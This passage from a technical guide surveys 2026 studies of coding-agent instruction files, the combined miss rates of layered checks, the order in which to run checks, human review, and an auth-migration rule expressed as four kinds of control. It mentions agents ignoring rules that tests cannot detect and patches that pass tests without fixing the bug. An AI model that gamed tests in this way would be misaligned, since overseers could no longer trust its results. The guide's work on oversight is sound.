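Real projects look somewhat like that second case. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits made by agents from 268 repositories. A language model turned each checkable instruction into a script that inspects a commit. The researchers accepted a script only if it passed enough test cases and agreed with at least one other script that the model had written independently.

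Agents complied more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they never followed. A team can look for the second group by comparing a few recent commits with its instruction file. Some of those instructions may need rewriting, and others may need a check to enforce them. The scripts can inspect only what reaches a commit, so they can't detect whether an agent ran the tests as instructed.

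Tsuchida and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They added one invented rule to the end of real instruction files, requiring the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. They phrased the rule in four ways: a direct order, an order with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function...") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without..."). The agents then worked on 86 ordinary programming tasks. This table gives the percentage of sessions in which every affected function had the comment.

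| Model | Order | Order with reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A session failed if the agent left out even one comment, so an agent that marked 95% of functions would pass only 77% of sessions with five functions. The rule is also harder to follow than most because no existing function has the comment to remind the agent. Still, the instruction is very simple, and one of the stronger agents of 2026 failed to follow it fully in more than a fifth of sessions. Newer models may do better.

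Both Claude models and gpt-oss followed the condition less often than either kind of order. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent must first notice that its action meets the condition. The best wording otherwise depended on the model. Adding a reason made no difference to Opus's compliance, lowered Sonnet's and raised gpt-oss's. A team with several agents should therefore test an important rule on each of them. The experiment used only one sentence per style, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentences. The two open-weight models scored very low, perhaps partly because they ran in a different harness from the Claude models.

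### Task success and cost

Most studies of instruction files measure whether agents finish more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, tested four pairs of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written an instruction file. Each pair attempted every task with no file, with a file the agent had generated using its built-in command, and with the developers' file. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

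| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

The averages are about 60%, 58% and 62%, and the current version of the paper concludes that neither kind of file has a statistically significant effect compared with having no file. With every model, the developers' files did at least as well as the generated ones. Some later papers cite this study as finding that instruction files reduce success. The February 2026 abstract said this, but even that version reported a small average gain from developers' files.

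The effect on cost is clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by about 19%, mainly because the files encouraged agents to run more tests, search more and read more files. Agents also used the tools that the files named. For instance, they ran the Python package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the instructions about testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell by 21% on these tasks and by 16% on SWE-bench, with no significant change in success.

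In contrast, a study by Lulla and colleagues, which Voria and colleagues cite, found that agents finished 28.6% faster and used 16.6% fewer tokens when a project had an AGENTS.md file. Whether such a file saves or adds work probably depends on what it tells the agent to do.

Many of the files described the layout of the repository, but this didn't help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. Agents can list folders and read documentation themselves, so an overview mostly repeats what they would find. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting all the other documentation. Generated files then improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. An instruction file can therefore be worth generating for a project with no other documentation.

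### Missing knowledge or missing skill

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that instruction files had no measurable effect on success. Claude Code and Codex attempted up to 17 tasks from three repositories, with no instructions, with the whole instruction file in the prompt, or with a set of topic files that the agent could choose to open. Over 288 runs, Claude Code succeeded in 53%, 56% and 56% of its attempts under these three conditions, in that order, and Codex in 59%, 57% and 53%. The sample was so small that the study would have missed a true effect of 30 percentage points more than 40% of the time.

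Khatri examined failures in which the agent had come close to succeeding, and found that they came from mistakes in design or detail that the instruction files could not have prevented. In one task, a program had to renew its login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a request had failed. A general description of the repository would not have corrected this poor design choice.

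One sentence in the instruction file of opshin, a compiler, seemed to save time but not to improve correctness. It warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without this warning, 2.4 times with the file in the prompt and 1.7 times with the topic files. Attempts with either the file or the topic files took about 24% less time. This result comes from one agent in one repository, so it could be due to chance, but an agent can't learn that a test suite is slow by reading the code.

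Researchers have had little success identifying which kinds of content help. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Gaikovina Kula (2026) had two models rebuild five small Python libraries from an instruction file alone. They tried all 31 combinations of five categories of content, including overviews, function descriptions and testing. GPT-5.4's rebuilt libraries passed all the original tests in 13% of attempts, and the smaller Gemma 4's never did. The best category for GPT-5.4 was a list of steps for rebuilding the library, at 16.25%, followed by testing at 12.5%. Each figure covers about 80 attempts, so the gap is three successful attempts, and each combination ran only once per library. The best results came from files with one to three categories, so they give no reason to include all five.

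*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that random rules improved an agent's performance as much as rules chosen by experts, so some of the benefit may come from the presence of rules rather than their content. The individual rules that helped were all prohibitions, such as not refactoring unrelated code. This is consistent with Tsuchida and colleagues' low scores for prohibitions, because those scores concern how an instruction is worded. "Never add a function without the comment" is worded as a prohibition but requires an extra line of code, whereas a rule against unrelated refactoring leaves the agent with less to do.

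### What task success leaves out

Benchmarks score a task by its tests, which can't detect a broken convention if the program behaves the same. Suppose an agent working on the web shop writes a request handler that queries the database directly, which the instruction file forbids. The page shows the right orders either way, so a study that measures only success would show no effect from the instruction.

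Tsuchida and colleagues' comment marker is the extreme case, because Python ignores comments and an agent could solve every task while breaking the rule every time. Following a convention can even lower the score, because it takes effort that could have gone into the task. Unlike these benchmarks, METR's maintainers took conventions into account, and they rejected some changes that passed the tests but ignored the project's conventions.

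The findings on success therefore support only the advice not to expect an instruction file to make an agent better at programming. To learn whether the file makes the agent follow the team's conventions, a team has to check the agent's work against them.

### Constraint decay: forgotten rules or harder tasks?

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to build the server for a blogging site from scratch. The required behaviour was always the same, and 291 checks tested it. The first set of tasks specified only a web framework, one of eight. Others added up to three requirements: a layered architecture, a particular database, and a library for accessing the database. In another 20 tasks, agents had to add missing features to existing projects, which brought the total to 100 tasks.

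The table gives the percentage of checks passed for some of the combinations, by the number of added requirements.

| Harness and model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 |

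The eight combinations that passed more than half the checks at the start lost an average of 30 percentage points, according to the May 2026 version. A later paper gives 27, perhaps from a revision. The data point mostly to harder tasks as the cause, although the name "constraint decay" suggests that agents lose track of rules as the list grows.

Dente and colleagues set a program's score to zero if it broke a structural requirement. Without this penalty, the average drop was 28 points instead of 30, so broken requirements account for very little of the drop. Among 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, only 1% failed mainly because of a broken requirement. About 71% were logic errors, in which the server started but behaved wrongly. The agents generally used the required database, but faulty queries to it caused many of these errors.

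The separate effects of the requirements are consistent with this. Requiring the database PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points and requiring SQLite lowered them by 14, while the layered architecture lowered them by 9. Requiring a database library as well as the database made almost no further difference. GPT-5.2 even recovered from 27% to 48% when the third requirement named a library, which Dente and colleagues attribute to clearer instructions. A program that must store its data in PostgreSQL can fail in more ways than one that can keep everything in memory, even if the agent remembers the whole request.

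A test of forgetting would need to use rules that take no skill to follow, such as the comment marker, and count how many the agent followed as more were added. The result is still a useful warning to teams that an architecture people find helpful can make the work harder for an agent, and that repeating the rule in capital letters won't fix a wrong query. The study's models are well behind current ones, so the size of the drop is probably out of date.

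### What teams write down

Cai and colleagues compared the rules in their 83 projects with a survey of 99 developers. The developers rated rules about system architecture most important, at 4.25 out of 5, but these made up only 2.7% of the total. The largest group, at 9.3%, was workflow rules, such as what to do before committing. The developers rated these among the least important.

The way teams write rules helps explain this. In the survey, 72% of developers generated rules with AI and then refined them, and 48% added a rule whenever the AI made a mistake. When an agent misnames a file, developers can see the mistake at once and easily forbid it in one line, but when the architecture declines gradually, no single mistake prompts them to add a rule.

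This habit also makes files grow. When developers changed the rules to correct the AI, they usually added a new one. Among 511 changes whose reasons the researchers classified, only 9 removed a rule because it was obsolete or redundant. Developers hesitate to delete a rule when nobody remembers why it is there, and *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a finding that 74% of the directives in popular repositories give no reason. A short reason may or may not make an agent more obedient, as the comment experiment showed, but it helps the next developer judge when the rule can be removed.

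Updating the rules seems to improve compliance. Cai and colleagues followed 160 rule changes and found that the share of relevant code that complied rose from 49% in the five commits before a change to 72% afterwards. The gain was largest for rules about dependencies, from 33% to 98%, and small for rules about documentation, from 34% to 40%. But developers often fix the code when they write the rule, so the rise doesn't measure how well agents follow the new text. Most of these projects also had only one or two contributors.

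### Instructions that the code contradicts

An instruction can be wrong from the start or become wrong when the code changes. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about file and folder locations in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. They estimate that 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs, the introductory files for human readers. When a code change made a statement stale, developers corrected it in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit.

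A low error rate per statement still affects many files. The files in this study averaged about eleven such statements. If 2.2% of statements are wrong, a file with eleven has a 22% chance of containing at least one error. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) found outdated references in 23% of 356 repositories. That paper checked names of functions and other pieces of code, so the similarity between the two percentages is partly luck. One of the files it examined refers to a function, `send_risk_lookup`, that the project no longer has.

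Rules about imports were much less accurate. Of the 184 that Ghimire and Damian could check, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. Such rules describe the architecture the team wants. An agent reads the rule in the instruction file but finds code that breaks it, and agents tend to copy the code around them. A better rule names the exceptions: "Request handlers go through the order store. Three files in `src/admin/` still break this rule. Do not copy them."

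Agents can also follow a stale instruction over correct code, as the title of *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) indicates. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a game whose combat specification still referred to old data fields after the developers had moved to a new system. An agent followed the specification and wrote code that calculated damage using the outdated fields. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. At the start of each session, a script now compares recent commits with a list of which document covers which part of the code, and warns the agent if the code has changed but its document hasn't.

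### OpenAI's short map

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI began with one large AGENTS.md file but later abandoned it. Lopopolo describes four problems. The file took up space in the agent's context that the task and the code needed. It presented so many rules as important that the agent couldn't tell which ones mattered and copied nearby patterns instead. The rules went out of date, and people stopped maintaining them. No tool could check whether so much text was complete or current.

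The team replaced the file with a table of contents of roughly 100 lines and moved the knowledge into a folder called `docs/`. The folder holds design decisions, product specifications, plans for current and finished work, a list of known technical debt and a generated description of the database. The agent starts with the short file and opens other documents as needed. Linters and CI jobs check that the documents are current, correctly structured and linked to each other. Another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

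Lopopolo reports no measurements, and the controlled studies found little evidence that length alone does harm. McMillan found no effect of length on compliance, and Gloaguen and colleagues found none on success or cost. But the longest developer-written file in Gloaguen and colleagues' study had about 2,000 words, far short of the "1,000-page instruction manual" that Lopopolo warns against. The stronger argument for the map is that it is easier to maintain. A tool can test whether a link works or a document has an owner, and a developer who changes the refund process has one short document to update.

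A map may still help an agent, even though Gloaguen and colleagues found that overviews don't. Their overviews mostly described folders, which an agent can list with one command. Lopopolo's map points the agent to decisions and plans it might not know existed.

### What only text can supply

The web shop's instruction file could be as short as this:

```markdown
# Web shop for bicycle parts

Most buyers are repair shops that reorder the same parts every week.
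Fast reordering matters more to them than browsing.

- An order that has left the warehouse cannot be cancelled.
  Offer a return instead.
- Prices are whole cents. Reports in src/legacy/ use euros because
  the accountant's software needs them. Leave those as they are.
- The browser tests take 10 minutes. Run the tests for the files
  you changed first.
- Before changing anything that returns money to a customer, read
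  docs/refunds.md. It explains the banks' deadlines.
```

The opening lines state the program's purpose. No type or test contains this information, yet it helps the agent choose between two designs that both work. If a user asks for a better order page, the stated purpose gives the agent a reason to put last week's order at the top.

The line about shipped orders records the decision that was missing when the agent built the cancel button. Once the developers write that decision down, someone can also turn it into a test.

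An agent that saw cents everywhere else would reasonably take the euro amounts for a mistake and "correct" them. A test might stop this, but the agent would not learn about the accountant's software from it, and may decide that the failing test is out of date.

The last two lines cover how the agent should work and where it should look. They add a few dozen tokens to every session but may prevent a long test run or a wrong guess about the banks.

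The file leaves out indentation, naming and forbidden imports, which most style guides for people begin with, because a formatter or linter can enforce those rules and flag mistakes right after the agent makes them. It also omits a list of folders and advice to write clean code. The shop may still want a longer style guide, for example on how to phrase error messages to customers. That can go in a separate document, with a line in this file about when to read it, and an AI reviewer can use the same document as its criteria.

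## How the four tiers combine

A defect reaches the web shop's customers if the agent writes it and every check misses it. Guidance lowers the chance that the agent writes it, and the other three tiers lower the chance that it gets through. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler argues that a team needs both guidance and checks, because an agent with only checks keeps repeating its mistakes and one with only guidance never finds out whether the rules worked. Adding another control helps mainly if it catches defects that the existing ones miss.

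### The combined miss rate

A check's miss rate is the share of defects it lets through. For three checks, A, B and C, the share that gets past all of them is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, if A missed) × P(C misses, if A and B missed)

This holds for any three checks. If we also assume the checks are independent, a defect that got past A is no harder for B to catch than any other defect, and one that got past both is no harder for C. Each factor then equals that check's ordinary miss rate. Suppose the shop's tests miss 40% of defects, its AI reviewer 30% and its linter 50%. If the three are independent, together they let through 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of defects.

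Now suppose that 20% of the defects are misunderstood requirements, which none of the three checks can detect, and that the individual miss rates stay the same. The tests miss all of that 20% and a quarter of the other 80%, which again makes 40%. By the same arithmetic, the reviewer misses an eighth of the other defects and the linter three eighths. The share that gets through is:

0.2 + 0.8 × ¼ × ⅛ × ⅜ ≈ 21%

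| Check, in order | Misses among all defects | Misses among defects that reach it, if independent | Misses among defects that reach it, if 20% are undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| AI reviewer | 30% | 30% | 56% |
| Linter | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| All three together | | 6% | 21% |

The linter catches half of all defects, but only 7% of those that get past the other two checks. A team that measures each check separately gets the same numbers in both cases, so it can't tell whether 6% or 21% of defects get through. It can learn more by trying a proposed check on bugs that customers have reported, since all of those got past the existing checks.

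Misunderstandings make up nearly all of the 21%, so even a fourth check that caught every ordinary defect would lower it by less than one percentage point. A person who caught half of the misunderstandings would lower it to about 11%.

The same applies to guidance. Suppose better instructions about the shop's interfaces prevented half of the detectable defects. The agent would write 60 defects instead of 100, but the number getting through would only fall from 20.9 to about 20.5. The team would spend less time on repairs, and customers would hardly notice. If a few lines about what the shop wants instead prevented half of the misunderstandings, the number getting through would fall to 10.9.

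### Checks that miss different defects

Total blindness to one kind of defect is an extreme case. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give a more general account, in which defects vary in how hard they are to find. Let *a* be the probability that check A misses a particular defect, and *b* the probability that B misses it. Even if the two checks work independently on each defect, the average over all defects is:

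P(both miss) = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

If the defects that are hard for A to find tend to be hard for B too, the covariance is positive and the checks miss more than independence predicts. If a team runs the same check twice, the covariance becomes the variance of *a*, which can't be negative. Repeating a check therefore never does better than independence predicts, and does worse if some defects are harder for it to find than others. Two different checks can do better than independence predicts if each is good at finding what the other tends to miss.

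Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested the programs. The table gives the percentage of faults missed.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| One round of testing | 47.2 | 49.3 |
| Two readings | 23.5 | 25.3 |
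| Two rounds of testing | 28.2 | 32.9 |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4 | 21.7 |
| One of each, allowing for the difficulty of each fault | 19.9 | 17.9 |

In the second program, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the readers missed, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. Testing was the weaker method in both programs, yet combining one reading with one round of testing missed fewer faults than two readings. This won't hold for every pair of checks, because the second check can be so weak that repeating the better one catches more faults. Each student used only one method, so Littlewood and colleagues calculated the combined rates from the results for each fault. Each program had only eight faults, so the general pattern matters more than the exact figures.

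AI reviewers show a similar pattern. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that when the model that had written the material reviewed it twice, it caught 42.7% of planted errors. When that model and a different one each reviewed it once, they caught 56.7%, but this was not significantly more than the strongest of the other models caught in two reviews.

Low overlap between two checks can also be misleading. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of automated check on 4,962 C++ programs, most of them written by AI. Sanitizers, which watch a running program for memory errors and similar faults, flagged 657 programs. A bounded model checker flagged 1,280. It searches for any input that could cause such a fault, but follows each loop only a limited number of times. Only 120 programs were flagged by both, although about 169 would have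 been expected by chance.

Some of this difference is useful. In one program, a counter overflowed after more than two billion passes through a loop. The sanitizer caught this, but the model checker followed only ten passes and reported no fault. However, the model checker had reached no verdict on 438 of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged, usually because it ran out of time or couldn't parse the code. Many of its findings involved inputs that the programming task ruled out. A team therefore has to look at why two checks disagree before concluding that they complement each other.

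### Human and AI review of the same bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of dependent misses. It uses 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people eventually found and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the other half only afterwards. In its first five comments, the best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of all the bugs but only 64.2% of those that people had missed before the merge.

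If human and AI reviewers missed bugs independently, 0.5 × 0.281 = 14% of bugs would get past both. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.358 = 17.9%, so together they catch 82.1% instead of 86%. The loss is fairly small, and the two together still catch many more bugs than either alone. The 50% for human reviewers comes from the way Yang and colleagues built the benchmark, so it doesn't measure how good people are at reviewing. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody found.

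The 82.1% figure is based on the assumption that the person and the AI review the change separately and then pool their findings. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study of expert developers in which AI-written reviews changed what people paid attention to. The developers found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. For an important change, a person could therefore write down their own concerns before reading the AI's comments.

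### Which check to run first

If a change has to pass every check, a team can save time by stopping at the first rejection. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the field, gives a simple rule for the best order of independent checks. The team divides the time each check takes by the probability that it rejects a change, then runs the checks from the lowest result to the highest. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits the rule to three authors who found it independently in the 1960s.

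| Check | Time | Share of changes it rejects | Time ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter | 5 seconds | 20% | 25 |
| AI review | 120 seconds | 15% | 800 |
| Tests | 600 seconds | 30% | 2,000 |

The tests reject twice as many changes as the AI review but take five times as long, so the review should come first. The expected times are:

- Linter, review, tests: 5 + 0.8 × 120 + 0.8 × 0.85 × 600 = 509 seconds
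- Linter, tests, review: 5 + 0.8 × 600 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 120 ≈ 552 seconds

Comparing two neighbouring checks shows why the rule works. Suppose they take times *c*₁ and *c*₂ and have rejection probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. Running check 1 first takes *c*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*c*₂ on average, and running check 2 first takes *c*₂ + (1 − *q*₂)*c*₁. The first average is smaller when *c*₁/*q*₁ is less than *c*₂/*q*₂. Swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order therefore always reduces the average time, until the whole list is sorted.

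A type checker should usually run near the start of the sequence because it is quick and rejects many changes. Guidance is not a step in the sequence because it does not accept or reject changes.

### What the ordering rule leaves out

The rule minimises only one quantity, such as time or money. If the AI review costs $2 and a test run uses five cents of server time, the review costs about $13 per rejection and the tests 17 cents. A team that cares more about money than time should therefore run the tests first.

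It also assumes that checks run one after another. If the shop starts the review and the tests together after the linter passes, and cancels the tests when the review rejects the change, the expected time falls to 427 seconds. This uses more computing, because the tests start on 80% of changes instead of 68%.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The rule treats every rejection as useful, so an AI reviewer would move up the order by raising more false alarms. A team can correct for this by counting only the rejections that are right. The review should then come after the tests if fewer than 40% of its rejections are right. The reviewer in the earlier example would go last, because its complaints were right 30% of the time without a verification step.

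Repair time can affect whether to stop at the first rejection. If the linter, the reviewer and the tests would each reject a different part of a change, stopping at the first rejection means the agent needs three rounds of repairs. Running all the checks and reporting every problem together may need only one. Either way, the final version has to pass every check, which takes 725 seconds in sequence, regardless of order.

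The rejection probabilities are also uncertain. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) calls the need for precise probabilities a significant drawback of such models. In the shop's case, rough estimates are good enough, because the review should still run before the tests as long as it rejects more than 6% of changes. Dependence between checks is harder to handle. If changes that fail the linter usually fail the tests too, the tests will reject fewer of the changes that reach them. Ünlüyurt notes that the general problem with dependent results is NP-complete, so no fast exact method is known for long lists. But three checks can run in only six orders, so a team can compare all six using its own records.

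Finally, the rule gives every defect the same weight. Böckeler recommends placing checks by how critical they are, as well as by cost and speed. The scan for leaked passwords, for example, should come early even if it almost never rejects anything. She also describes checks that aren't tied to a single change, such as searches for unused code, which can run on a schedule.

### Why separate gains don't add up

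The calculations so far concern how many defects get through. Two experiments instead measured whether agents finish more tasks when a harness has several controls.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that revised a coding agent's harness over ten rounds. The revisions raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 89 command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. The researchers then tested four parts of the new harness by adding each one alone to the original. A memory containing twelve lessons raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points, better tools raised it by 3.3, and middleware code that made the agent do a final check before finishing raised it by 2.2. A longer system prompt lowered it by 2.3 points.

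The gains from the three helpful parts add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, middleware and prompt all push the agent to verify its work again, so together they use up its limited time on repeated checks.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar shortfall in *EviACT*, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 300 real bugs. A search step that limited the agent to a few likely places in the code added 2.0 points to the success rate. A gate that rejected patches that didn't compile added 7.2, and one that required the tests for the bug to pass before the full suite ran added 6.8. These gains add up to 16.0 points, but all three controls together added only 12.7.

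These shortfalls could occur even if the controls don't interfere with each other, because a task that either of two controls would rescue counts towards both separate gains but only once towards the combined gain. Multiplying the shares of failures that remain under each control, as with miss rates, allows for this overlap. For Lin and colleagues, the calculation also has to include the harmful prompt, because the full harness contains it.

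| Success rate (%) | Lin and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Without the controls | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Expected by adding the separate gains | 78.5 | 84.3 |
| Expected if the controls are independent | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Measured with all of them | 77.0 | 81.0 |

Both measured results are only about one point below what independence predicts, and one point is about one task in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. Ordinary overlap and the harmful prompt therefore explain most of the shortfall. The 30 hardest tasks provide better evidence of interference. The agent solved 63.3% of them with the memory alone and 53.3% with the full harness, but this is a difference of only three tasks.

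Controls can also make each other more effective. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, the savings from using each control alone added up to 15,300 tokens per task, but using all three together saved 64,200. One reason is that the search step works best with the error log from a failing test, which the agent has only when the test gate is also present.

Most of the gain in that experiment came from enforcing the checks. The agent solved 81.0% of the tasks when a failed check blocked the next step, but only 72.7% when it received the same results and could ignore them. Even with enforcement, 12 of 100 successful patches that the researchers examined passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, which is the usual limit of tests.

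There is some evidence that one tier can make another more effective. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) reports a small preliminary experiment in which a reviewer caught more planted defects in more tightly constrained code.

It is hard to predict what a new control will break. In Lin and colleagues' study, an agent revised the harness and predicted the effects of each revision. It foresaw about half of the tasks that a revision would fix, but only 11% of the tasks that a revision would break. A team that adds a control should therefore rerun some tasks that its agents could already do.

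### Supervision in layers

For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners and surveyed 50 graduates of one university's computer science programme, mostly senior engineers and technical leads. They describe three layers of supervision: specifications and instruction files, automated checks, and people. No layer was enough by itself, and even careful specifications can't settle every design question in advance.

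Teams often deliberately repeat the same rule in more than one layer. A convention may appear in both an instruction file and a linter, so that the linter catches violations when the agent ignores the file or the file is out of date. The repetition is worthwhile because the two controls fail for different reasons, but the two copies can become inconsistent. Böckeler lists contradictions between controls as an open problem, along with how far to trust an agent to choose between them.

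One interviewee said that AI-generated changes built up for several months, faster than human reviewers could check them, until the team had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it. The interviewee thought the team might have noticed the problem sooner without AI, because they would have written less code.

These accounts come from five people, one of whom is an author of the paper, and the study didn't measure defects. They show how some teams divide the work, but not which division works best.

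### Where human review belongs

One interviewee estimated that reviewing an AI-generated implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. People therefore have to choose what to read, and their time is most useful on what the other controls can't check.

The most important of these is whether the agent is building what somebody wants. A person can often check this before any code exists. If the agent's plan for the cancel button includes the line "refund the customer if the order has already shipped", the shop's owner can correct it in seconds. In a finished change of 400 lines, the same decision might be a single condition that looks reasonable. The interviewee quoted above put two thirds of the team's time into refining specifications. Team members also watched the agent work and interrupted it when it went in the wrong direction.

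People also need to decide trade-offs between goals. Suppose an agent makes the shop's order page faster by storing each customer's orders for a minute. The tests pass, but a customer who cancels an order may still see it as active. An AI reviewer can point this out, but somebody responsible for the shop has to decide whether the speed is worth the confusion. They also need to judge how a change will affect later work. Yang and colleagues found that people were better than AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. This is a reason for people to spend less time looking for crashes and more time considering whether the next change will be harder to make.

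Changes with wide effects deserve human review because mistakes in them do more damage and AI reviewers are more likely to miss them. In Yang and colleagues' data, AI reviewers found fewer bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. They also did worse when the bug wasn't visible in the changed lines. Such bugs were more common in two large private codebases at one company, where the AI reviewers' performance fell by as much as 25.5%. In the web shop, a change to the order store or the database layout can affect every page, while rewording one page affects little else. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees said somebody should understand every statement in a database migration, though nobody may need to understand the code of a short-lived prototype.

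The shop can estimate where an hour of human review saves the most time. Suppose that, after all the automated checks, one in four changes to the database layout still has a defect, which takes 20 hours to fix. For changes to page wording, the figures are one in 25 and one hour. If a person catches half of the remaining defects, reviewing a database change saves 0.25 × 0.5 × 20 = 2.5 hours on average. Reviewing a wording change saves 0.04 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.02 hours, or a little over a minute. It is therefore worth spending an hour on the database change, while even a five-minute review of the wording change would take longer than the time it saves.

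These estimates may be wrong, and a team will only find out if it checks the changes it considers safe, for example by having a person read a few at random each month. If the reviewer finds no defects in 30 of these changes, the true defect rate is probably below 10%, because a rate of 10% would produce a clean sample only 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% of the time. The rate could be higher if the reviewer misses defects.

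## Choosing a tier for a rule and moving it

A tech lead writing for freeCodeCamp describes reviewing a pull request in which an agent had added three endpoints, addresses at which other programs can call a server. The diff was clean, the tests passed, and the permission checks were sensible. But the codebase had two authentication modules, which establish who is making a request. The old one looked users up in MongoDB and the new one in MySQL. The agent had built all three endpoints on the old module, although the team had spent the previous quarter moving to the new one.

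The tests passed because user records existed in both databases during the migration. Only the tech lead knew the unwritten rule that new endpoints use the new module, and the migration schedule was in a Slack thread from six months earlier. The lead noticed the problem on a second reading. O'Reilly gives a similar example, in which an agent imports an email library into the core of a billing system. The tests pass there too, because ordinary feature tests don't check which parts of a program may use which libraries.

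This mistake is more likely during migrations because agents copy the code they find. The software consultancy INNOQ warns that an agent in a codebase with three ways of handling errors will reproduce all three.

Suppose the web shop is halfway through the same migration. Its old module is `auth/v1`, its new one is `auth/v2`, and 40 endpoints in 25 files still use `v1`. The developers could put the rule in any of the four tiers.

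### One rule written four ways

As guidance, the rule is a few lines in AGENTS.md:

```markdown
- New endpoints identify the customer with src/auth/v2. The old module,
  src/auth/v1, reads a database that we will switch off in June.
  Many files in src/handlers/ still use v1. Do not copy them.
```

The agent reads this before it designs the endpoint, so it may never make the mistake. It also learns the reason, which helps in cases the rule doesn't mention. But it may not follow the instruction in a long session, and nothing will report the failure.

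As a judgement control, the rule is a line in the AI reviewer's criteria:

```markdown
- Report any new endpoint that identifies the customer through auth/v1,
  directly or through a helper. Changes to old endpoints are fine.
```

The reviewer can tell from the diff whether an endpoint is new. It can also detect when the agent called a helper that uses `v1` or copied part of `v1` into another file. It will miss some cases, and it needs the rule as much as the coding agent does. The freeCodeCamp tech lead points out that an AI reviewer without information about the migration would have missed the same problem as the agent that wrote the endpoints.

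As a mechanical control, the rule is an import ban for dependency-cruiser:

```js
{
  name: "no-new-use-of-auth-v1",
  severity: "error",
  comment: "auth/v1 reads the old database. Use SignedInCustomer.from " +
           "in src/auth/v2 instead.",
  from: { path: "^src/", pathNot: ["^src/auth/v1/", ...filesStillOnV1] },
  to:   { path: "^src/auth/v1/" },
}
```

The list `filesStillOnV1` names the 25 old files. It works as a ratchet if the developers only remove names from it. The ban catches every direct import of `v1` in any other file, and its error message gives the replacement. But an agent can still add a new endpoint to one of the 25 listed files without breaking the ban. It can also import a helper from a listed file and so use `v1` indirectly. *Mechanical constraints for agents*, one developer's account of adding such rules to a codebase, recommends catching this indirect use with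 a test that follows the whole import graph.

As a structural control, the rule is a type that only the new module can create. The shop's order store already requires a `SignedInCustomer`, so the developers can move that type into `v2`:

```ts
// src/auth/v2.ts
export class SignedInCustomer {
  private constructor(private readonly userId: UserId) {}
  get id() { return this.userId; }

  static async from(request: Request) {
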